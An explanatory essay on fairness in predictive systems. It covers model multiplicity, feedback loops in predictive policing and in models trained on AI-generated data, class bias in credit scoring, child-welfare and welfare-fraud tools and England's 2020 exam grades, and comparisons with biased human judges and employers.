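The supposed trade-off between accuracy and fairness also assumes that the developer starts with the fairest of the most accurate models, but developers rarely check whether they have. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Two such models can make the same number of mistakes but misjudge different people.

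Suppose two models judge 100 men and 100 women who have applied to be laboratory technicians, and 50 of each are suitable.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable men rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Unsuitable men accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Suitable women rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Unsuitable women accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Men accepted | 60 | 50 |
| Women accepted | 40 | 50 |

An employer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model, and might choose A only because an engineer built it first. Small decisions can cause such differences between models. For example, years of unbroken employment and total years of experience may be about equally useful inputs, but using the first penalizes people who took time off to care for children. Random choices in training can also cause differences, as with bias amplification.

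Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a model with a disparate impact usually has an alternative that performs equally well and discriminates less. They want the law to require companies to look for one. Under US disparate impact law, an employer or lender can defend a harmful practice by showing that it serves a business need, but this defense is weaker if another model would serve that need with less harm. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the argument to COMPAS. Their equalized odds model is a rough illustration because it was nearly as accurate as the model it replaced and had a much smaller gap in false positives.

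Whether a better alternative exists in a particular case has to be tested. If the predictions are already perfect, there isn't one, because there are no mistakes to redistribute. If the base rates differ, even the best alternative has to satisfy Chouldechova's equation, so searching for one can remove only the part of a disparity that the base rates don't make unavoidable. Equal accuracy also means little if the models predict a poor proxy for the outcome that matters.

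If a developer trains 200 models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on a test set, that gap is probably small partly by luck. The developer should decide before the search how much accuracy may vary, then check the chosen model on people whose data was not used to train or select it.

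## How do predictions shape the data that later models learn from?

Fairness measures compare predictions with a fixed set of records, but predictions can also change later records through a feedback loop: a model makes predictions, an institution acts on them, its actions affect what gets recorded, and the next model learns from the new records. The loop requires that the actions affect the records. Rain gauge readings don't meet this condition, since acting on a forecast doesn't change how much rain the gauge collects. Police records often do, because officers record many offenses only because they were there to see them.

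### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol is a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. Its makers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate for its area:

predicted rate at time *t* = *μ* + Σ *θω*e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>, summed over the area's past crimes.

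Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time of each past crime, *θ* is how much further crime each one is expected to set off, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. Police send extra patrols to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime from Oakland, California. They also estimated drug use without police data, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Given those records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

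Up to this point there was no loop, because the simulated patrols did not affect the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data each day. The algorithm rated it increasingly likely that most of the crime was in the places it had already targeted.

PredPol objected that its product leaves out arrests and drug offenses, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because a health survey existed to check it against, and that the data included reported incidents that led to no arrest. Lum also points out that the loop would arise even if the original records were representative. That is the strongest reply because it doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, but it does depend on how much extra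 crime patrols find, and the 20% was an assumption. Oakland's police decided against predictive policing, so the study describes only what the algorithm would have recommended.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

A smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. A city has two districts with equal crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded crimes in the north and 40 in the south. Each day the department divides 100 patrols in proportion to its records. A patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and no crime gets recorded without a patrol. On average, the first three days look like this:

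| Day | Patrols north / south | Crimes found north / south | Total records north / south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 | 66 / 44 |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 | 72 / 48 |
| 3 | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 | 78 / 52 |

The north's share stays at 60%, so the loop neither amplifies nor corrects the bias. After 100 days the totals are 660 and 440. The department has eleven times as much data as it started with, and all of it seems to confirm that the north has more crime.

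*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) added chance to this process with an urn model. The urn holds one red ball for each recorded crime in one area and one black ball for each in the other. The color of a ball drawn each day decides where a single officer goes. The ball goes back in, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in with it. With equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share of red averages 60%, with a typical deviation of about 5 percentage points. If it starts with 3 and 2, the average is the same but the typical deviation is 20 points. So when two areas have the same crime rate, a few early arrests could permanently determine how often police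 go to each, whatever that rate is.

Dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime is milder than sending every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime. Under the second rule, if the north started with 51 records and the south with 49, every patrol would always go north. The south would stay at 49 because no officers would be there to record more crime.

### When one district has slightly more crime

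If the true crime rates differ even slightly, proportional patrols no longer preserve the starting shares. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their urn model, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In their example, an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other. The second area ends up with every patrol, although a fair division would give it 11/21 of them, or about 52%.

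The runaway can take a long time, however. Discarding old data speeds it up, even though that sounds like good practice. Suppose the south has the 11% rate and both districts start with 100 records. If the department uses only the previous day's records, the ratio of southern to northern patrols grows by 10% a day on average, so the south gets 72% of patrols after 10 days and over 99% after 50. If the department keeps every record, the south takes about 80 years to reach two-thirds of patrols.

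Crimes that residents report slow the feedback loop between patrols and crime records, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas where estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the first. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. When reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, their formula gives that area about 60%, which is 3 points too high.

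Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. The department keeps each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. With 60 patrols in the north and 40 in the south, it keeps 40% of the 6 northern crimes and 60% of the 4 southern ones:

0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

The new records show equal crime, and the north's share drifts toward half. If the southern rate is 11%, the department keeps 2.64 southern crimes for every 2.4 northern ones, which is the correct ratio. It could also keep every record and give each crime a weight that shrinks as patrols increase, as survey statisticians do when they have interviewed too many people of one kind. In simulations with the actual PredPol algorithm, trained on the previous 180 days, filtering the data brought predictions close to the true rates, though the predictions still fluctuated a lot.

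The correction removes only the effect of how many patrols went to each area. If crime rates are equal but officers in the north stop and search more people, so that each patrol there finds 50% more crime, the corrected data will show 50% more crime in the north. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered and reported crimes don't follow the true rates.

### What has happened in real cities?

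Nearly all of the evidence for feedback loops in policing comes from simulations. Unlike the Oakland study, The Markup (2021) analyzed real predictions, more than 5.9 million that PredPol had delivered to dozens of US law enforcement agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods PredPol targeted and the rest. This pattern could come from biased records, real differences in crime, a feedback loop or a mix of these, and the predictions alone aren't enough to tell which.

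A randomized trial in Los Angeles compared days when an algorithm of the type PredPol uses chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two. This is good evidence that the algorithm was not much worse than the analysts in the short run, but both may have been biased, and the trial did not examine how patrols shift after long use.

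Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records in a simulation comparing PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever crimes have recently clustered. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so *k* officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>. The simulation lasted 300 days and covered eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates.

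PredPol and hot-spot policing both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its patrols became more unevenly spread among neighborhoods over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with hot-spot policing based on the last month of crimes, and in three with a version that used at least a year of records. So these loops aren't unique to machine learning, and a method that starts out fairer may not stay fairer.

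The direction of the bias also varied, with PredPol's patrols drifting toward Black neighborhoods when it used records of aggravated assault and, in most settings, toward White neighborhoods when it used records of all crimes. The racial gap sometimes shrank for a while because patrols were moving from one group's neighborhoods to the other's, and it might have grown again in a longer simulation. The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and ignores any deterrent effect of patrols, so it shows how the methods react to those records, not how Baltimore's residents would fare.

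Switching to crimes that victims report would weaken the loop, but it can introduce a different bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims rarely reported crimes had fewer predicted hot spots than their crime rates justified. People there would get too little protection instead of too much policing.

### Models that learn from other models

Language models and image generators can create a feedback loop without anyone acting on a prediction, because their output goes onto the web, where developers collect training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was near zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.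 The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. These figures count pages that include any such text, and developers filter what they collect, so the share in training data could be quite different.

When models learn from earlier predictions, the harm depends partly on how a model answers when it is unsure. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of women in healthcare who could be either nurses or doctors, where two-thirds are nurses. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels all of them "nurse". If people post those labels online and half of all new labels come from the model, the share of photos labeled "nurse" climbs from 67% toward 83%. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse", the share stays at 67%.

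Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs stays within some small amount *δ* of the bias in its training data. (This is a different property from the calibration of risk scores.) Suppose each round adds *m* examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the latest model. They proved that, however many rounds there are,

total added bias ≤ (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m* × *δ*.

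The limit follows from a short calculation. Let *b* be the extra bias in the training data once it has stopped changing. The model adds at most *δ*, so its labels have an extra bias of at most *b* + *δ*. The human labels have none, so in the worst case *b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + *δ*). Solving this gives *b* = (*k*/*m*)*δ*, and adding *δ* gives the formula. If *δ* is 2 percentage points and a quarter of new examples come from models, the bias can grow by at most 2.7 points. If nine-tenths come from models, the limit is 20 points, and if there is no new human data, there is no limit.

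Their experiments fit this fairly well. The feedback loop was stable for ordinary object recognition, but it significantly amplified gender bias in labeling what people in pictures were doing, where the first model's *δ* was already large. Generated text became more toxic and repetitive, though much less so when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable sequence.

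The theorem assumes that people keep labeling as they always did. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that they won't, because people who pick up a model's bias pass it on in their own decisions and writing. If so, some of the *m* "human" examples would be biased too, and the limit would no longer hold. But the hiring experiment they cite tested only whether people follow a biased model, and did not include training a new model on the results.

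### Does synthetic data always make bias worse?

Image experiments suggest that training on generated pictures does not consistently amplify bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures in two training collections with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone in models trained on the resulting collections. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. They suggest that the original pictures were already biased in the same direction, so the substitutes added little, and that Stable Diffusion drew faces so badly that models learned less about who was in the picture. Newer generators draw better faces, which would remove this accidental protection. The study also covered only one generation of replacement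 and kept the human captions.

Repeated training on synthetic text gives more cause for concern. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that models trained on earlier models' outputs over several generations became less accurate and less fair. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with short professional biographies. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written ones, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process. After each round the model read real biographies and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gap between men and women combines the differences across 28 professions:

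gap = √(average of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²).

The table gives this gap in percentage points. In the second row, the model completed human biographies from their openings. In the third and fourth, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples.

| Training after the first round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
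| Model's completions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Model's own biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Model's own biographies, restarting from an earlier model each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The first row shows that repeated training does not widen the gap by itself. In the second row, the model recognized female nurses better than male ones, and this gap grew from 9 to 43 points even though about half of the text in the average biography was still written by humans.

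In the third row, the model was breaking down. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would get, and it became worse at recognizing professions. A model that is failing for everyone can have a small gap, so the small gap here doesn't show that the loop corrected itself. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias is an early warning of such collapse. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the knowledge score barely changed. The experiment used a single small model and added no new human text after the start, so it is close to the worst case in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

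### Breaking the loop

Sampling answers at random protects against one kind of amplification but not against the gradual loss of rare material. If one document in a collection of 1,000 is in a minority dialect, and a model that imitates the collection perfectly generates 1,000 more, the chance that none of the new documents is in that dialect is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%. In that case, later models trained only on that output could never recover the dialect. Real collections are much larger, which slows the loss, but only new human writing can reverse it. Developers can also try to keep model output out of their data. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked machine translations to avoid training their translation system on its own output.

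When outcomes are missing from the data, an institution can collect some by making a few decisions at random. A police department might send 10% of its patrols to randomly chosen districts, and a lender might approve a few randomly chosen applicants below its cutoff. Without such tests, a lender discovers only some of its mistakes. When it wrongly approves someone, the resulting default makes the next model stricter, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. Retraining can therefore reduce a bias in a group's favor while leaving a bias against that group in place for years.

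Random exploration is slow and carries risks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crime rates of 10% and 11%, the department would need about 15,000 random patrols in each district. The lender will lose money on some of the extra loans. A court could learn something by releasing a few more people, at some risk to the public, but it could hardly jail people at random to improve its data. Where such experiments are unacceptable, institutions have to use outcomes recorded by someone else, such as victim surveys or another lender's repayment records, and check who is missing from that data.

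## How do these systems treat people of different social class?

Researchers study class less than race or gender, partly because class covers income, education, occupation and where people live, and few institutions record all four. Most studies use a measure of only one, such as a marketing firm's income estimates or a neighborhood's poverty rate.

Institutions also have little legal reason to check for class bias. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Dutch equality law forbids discrimination by race, gender, nationality, sexual orientation or marital status, but does not list class. The code for Rotterdam's welfare fraud model included a test for bias by gender, age, district and relationship status, but not by debt or income, and the city never ran the test.

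In the known cases, class seems to matter because poorer people leave different records, public agencies watch them more closely, and some rules happen to suit the better-off.

### Thin credit files

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, mostly from how they repaid earlier ones. People who have borrowed little have "thin" files, so their scores are based on less data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined the credit records of 50 million Americans with a marketing firm's data on income and other traits. About 69% of low-income mortgage applicants had thin files, compared with about 33% of other applicants.

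The scores were also less accurate for poorer applicants. When one applicant later fell at least 90 days behind on a loan and another did not, the score ranked the two correctly 87% of the time if both had higher incomes and 79% if both had low incomes. If lenders had refused an applicant, the researchers checked whether that person kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

Unreliable scores can keep good borrowers out even if the errors are random. A lender who knows that a score is unreliable should give it less weight and rely more on the average for similar applicants:

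estimate = group average + *r* × (score − group average),

where *r* runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the lender approves anyone with an estimate of 80 or more, and two applicants both score 90 but come from groups that average 70. If *r* is 0.8 for the first applicant, the estimate is 86 and the lender approves the loan. If *r* is 0.4 for the second, the estimate is 78 and the lender refuses. Noise has the opposite effect in a group whose average is above the cutoff, because it protects people with bad scores.

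The accuracy gap between the two income groups came mainly from the credit files, and better software did not close it. Blattner and Nelson trained machine learning models on hundreds of details from those files. The gap was 7.7 percentage points with one model for everyone, 7.4 with a separate model for each group, and 7.6 when they gave the two groups equal weight in training.

They then simulated what lenders would do if scores were as reliable for disadvantaged applicants as for everyone else.

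| Applicants | Approved at present | Approved with equally reliable scores | Approval rate of the comparison group | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial and ethnic minorities | 37.4% | 45.4% | 54.5% | 47% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.5% | 4% |

According to the study's summary, equally precise scores could cut the disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half. For approval rates, this holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. The typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants. Low-income borrowers also defaulted more often (6.7% of those approved, compared with 3.8% of other approved borrowers), and a more accurate score would identify bad risks as well as good ones.

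The simulation holds people's incomes and risks fixed and assumes that lenders compete until they make no profit. It also leaves out the later effects of refusing someone a loan. A person who is refused can't build a record of repaying that loan, so their next score is also based on little data. This feedback loop resembles the one in policing, except that it keeps the poorer person's file empty instead of adding records to it.

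### Families whose lives are in public databases

Government agencies often have the opposite problem of holding too much information about poor people. An article in Scientific American traces this to a movement whose investigators asked neighbors, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy to confirm the stories of people seeking relief. Modern agencies can check such stories against databases.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20, and county staff decide whether to investigate. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says the tool draws on 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction, and jail bookings.

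If two equally depressed parents see therapists, one funded by the county and the other paid for privately, only the first parent's treatment appears in the county's data. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported by Youth Today, found that use of such county services could add up to three points to a child's score. In the second version of the tool, a score above 17 triggered an investigation by default if there was a child of 16 or younger, unless a supervisor overrode it in writing. Three points could move a family from 15, where staff had full discretion, to 18. A family gets no score if the county holds only basic details about them, such as age and address.

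Both versions used simple forms of machine learning. The first used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight fitted to past cases (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The second used a variant, LASSO, that discards inputs with little predictive value, and it kept 126 of 451. The first version also used records of welfare payments and food aid. The developers dropped these because the data no longer matched what the model had learned from, not to make the tool fairer to the poor.

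The second version predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years, as a stand-in for serious harm. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Virginia Eubanks, who has written a book on automated public services, criticized that prediction on NPR because some families get reported far more often than others. The developers later dropped it, partly because repeated calls could reflect a custody dispute.

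Vaithianathan and colleagues tested whether the score measures more than contact with the authorities by comparing it with records from a children's hospital that most local families use, whatever their income. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 73% higher after a high-risk report than after other reports. The hospital's records are useful evidence because they don't depend on a family using public services. But poor children may get hurt more often for reasons other than abuse, such as unsafe housing.

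The developers also checked hospital visits for cancer, which abuse doesn't cause. Across all children, the difference in cancer visits could have been due to chance. But for children who were not Black, the odds of a visit were 68% higher after a high-risk report (95% confidence interval: 16% to 143%). This suggests that the score may partly reflect something other than abuse that sends children to the hospital.

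When choosing among models, the developers considered whether accuracy was similar for Black children and others, but they don't list income among their criteria. Later studies looked at how staff treated poorer families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that, among the highest-scoring reports in Allegheny, the share investigated did not seem to vary with neighborhood poverty. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, found no gap in investigations by socioeconomic status, even between families with the same predicted risk. These results are reassuring about the staff, but the studies didn't test whether poorer families get higher scores than they should. If public records wrongly raise a family's score from 15 to 18, staff who treat that family like any other with an 18 will carry the error into their decisions.

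The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) objects that the tool uses facts families can never change, which keeps them from escaping their pasts. It also criticizes the developers for calling one of their thresholds for choosing inputs "rather arbitrary", even though the choice of threshold could determine whether a history of receiving benefits counted against a family.

### Scoring people on welfare

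The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The model added up the results of 500 small decision trees, each of which used up to nine questions about a person. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language, relationships, money problems and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Investigators visited some of them at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

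Braun and colleagues obtained the model, and the city accidentally gave them the data it had learned from. They first compared the scores of real groups. Then they made copies of the data, changed one or more facts about everyone in each copy, such as gender, and scored the copies. They counted a person as flagged if their score was in the range of the top 10%.

| Comparison | How much likelier the first is to be flagged |
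|---|---|
| People with money problems and people without | More than 2 times |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Braun and colleagues could not tell whether the model was more often wrong about people in debt, because the city withheld the labels that recorded who had broken the rules. The higher scores are therefore not proof of bias. There are still good reasons to doubt the model. Age was its most important input, yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The data also included people the city had investigated because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a targeted group.

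The model was not very accurate for anyone. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found violations in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means one and a half times as many violations, about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule. The violations included failures to report a change in circumstances, which could be honest mistakes.

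Everyone in this experiment was on welfare, so it compared poor people only with other poor people. The model never scored people with good salaries who cheated on their taxes. An audit of the model can't detect this difference in treatment, because it comes from the decision to build a fraud detector for welfare.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors criticized it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city said its own tests had also found bias that it could not remove. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have spotted the problem before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers another city's attempt to avoid such bias.

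The best-known Dutch case is the childcare benefits scandal, which came to light in 2019. The authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating, most of them from migrant backgrounds, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Officials used a machine learning model to select some of the parents they investigated, and critics objected that its inputs included income and whether a parent was Dutch. Braun and colleagues say that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, so it would be wrong to blame it for all of the accusations, even though people often describe the case as an algorithm scandal.

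### Is it class, race or both?

Race and class go together in most of these places, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose a tool flags 30% of poor families and 10% of better-off families, and pays no attention to race. If 60% of Black families and 20% of white families are poor, it flags

- Black families: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%
- white families: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

An audit by race alone would find a gap of 8 percentage points, but an audit by race and income would find no racial gap among either poor or better-off families. The two audits suggest different remedies, and only the second would show that the tool flags poor white families three times as often as better-off white ones.

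Poverty may explain part of the racial gap in child protection, but it doesn't explain all of it. About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites several studies in which racial gaps in reports and foster care shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers accounted for income. It also cites a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

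Adjusting for income can also hide discrimination. If employers pay Black workers less, a comparison of Black and white families with equal incomes leaves out the harm that comes from the lower pay. Comparisons with and without the adjustment are both useful, as long as the researcher says which question each one answers.

Disadvantages of race and class sometimes add up. In Rotterdam, the migrant mother was more likely to be flagged than the mother with money problems, who was more likely to be flagged than women in general. In the mortgage study, the two disadvantages had different causes. Noisy credit scores explained nearly half of the approval gap for minority applicants but almost none of the gap for poor applicants. A bank that used race as a rough substitute for class would therefore greatly overestimate the help that poor applicants would get from better credit files.

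### Grades based on a school's past

England's 2020 exam grades show that a system can favor better-off students without using machine learning or any information about students' class. The government canceled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students. The exams regulator then used a statistical formula to adjust the grades, so that generous schools would not gain an advantage over strict ones.

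After a public consultation, Ofqual, the regulator, decided that the formula would give more weight to a school's past results in the subject than to its teachers' grades. The formula predicted how many of each grade the school would have received, with some allowance for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and gave out those grades in rank order. If it predicted no A* grades, the highest grade, for a school's 25 mathematics students, the top student couldn't get one, however good they were. Ofqual also chose to ignore any trend of improvement because it thought including trends could be unfair. This counted against schools that were improving quickly.

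Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* has a separate section on schools with few students in a subject, where past results are a poor guide. Classes of about five students or fewer kept their teachers' grades. For classes of up to about 15, the formula combined teachers' grades with past results. This made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were higher on average than the formula's, and private schools had more small classes. The share of A and A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, rose from the year before by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

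The rule on small classes may not explain all of that difference, but it gave an advantage to students whose parents could pay for small classes, without anyone having to intend it. After protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades on August 17, 2020. Students got their teacher's grade or the calculated one, "whichever was higher", according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

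### Household goods and medical advice

Class can also affect how well a system recognizes the things people own. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested commercial image recognition systems on photographs of everyday items from homes around the world and compared their accuracy across household incomes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households earning less than $50 a month than for those earning more than $3,500. In one example, the systems mistook bars of soap in a home in Nepal for food.

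The likely cause is that training pictures come mostly from richer countries, where soap often comes in a bottle with a pump. However, most of the poorest homes were in poor countries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of income from that of geography. It doesn't show how well the systems would do in a poor family's home in Chicago.

Language models can treat people differently depending on the income stated in a prompt. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency room cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical details but different descriptions of the patient's background, including one version that gave no background. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and often suggested only basic tests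 or none for low- or middle-income patients.

Income can justify changing some advice, such as which of two equally effective drugs to buy, but it doesn't affect whether a patient needs a scan to find a bleed. Richer patients may also have gotten bad advice, since some of the extra scans may have been unnecessary. Real patients rarely state their income, so a model would have to infer it from an address, a job or a way of writing. Tests that give the model a patient's income don't measure how often it makes such inferences.

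### When a high score brings help

The strongest argument for these systems is that poor people can benefit when institutions know more about them. When lenders in Blattner and Nelson's simulation saw only a credit score, 12.6% of the low-income applicants they refused were good borrowers. When lenders also used other information about applicants, as they do in reality, the share was 6.2%, and the approval rate for low-income applicants was 2 percentage points higher.

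Machine learning also improved predictions for low-income applicants, but a gap with higher-income applicants remained. In one test, the standard credit score ranked pairs of low-income applicants correctly 74% of the time. The best machine learning model did so 81% of the time, close to the standard score's 83% for higher-income applicants. However, more accurate predictions don't guarantee more loans.

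How an institution uses a score matters as much as the score's accuracy. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares Allegheny County's screening tool with Hello Baby, a second county model that directs families to different levels of early support. A family mistakenly given a high score may be investigated if the score comes from the screening tool, or offered help it doesn't need if the score comes from Hello Baby.

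The county also uses machine learning to assess people who seek housing services. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes three models, which predict whether someone will go to jail, be hospitalized for a mental health problem or make at least four emergency room visits in the next 12 months. Here a record of hardship can help a person get services, because it is evidence of need.

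People the county knows little about risk losing out. The two health models count only treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A homeless person who has no Medicaid coverage, or who avoids hospitals, may look less needy than they are. An interview might reveal their need, but the models use county records instead of people's own answers.

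## Are the human decisions they replace any less biased?

An unfair model can still be an improvement if the people who would otherwise decide are worse. The economist Mullainathan describes US criminal courts as inconsistent, mistaken and unequal. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

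A model normally gives the same score to the same inputs, and anyone with access to it can change one input at a time to see how the score changes. Nobody can run that test on a judge, who may not know the real reasons for a decision.

### Identical applications to 108 employers

The best evidence on how employers treat applicants comes from fake applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 of them to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one manager's habits would not determine the result. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

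Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, so for every 100 contacts that Black applicants received, white applicants received about 109. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the only strong assumption the comparison needs is that employers read the names as signs of race and not of something else, such as class.

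The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than one or two of them. Men and women had equal chances of being contacted on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a central office, which may mean that standard procedures reduce discrimination.

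Kline and colleagues could not tell whether a person or a program had rejected an application. Racial gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some employers discriminated more than others. The software could still have contributed to the average gap.

Measuring one company's bias took up to 1,000 job applications. A company could test a screening model the same way in an afternoon, change the model and test it again. This is an advantage of algorithms, but outsiders rarely have the access they need to run such tests.

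### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. They trained a model on New York City records to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges were required to consider under state law. They use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear.

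In their simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk could have reduced crime in this sense by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges' mistakes included releasing almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. More than half of those released did not come back to court.

The city could also have reduced racial disparities while keeping most of these gains. Ranking defendants by risk alone would have left the racial mix in jail about the same as under the judges, but the disparities shrank when the researchers deliberately limited the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

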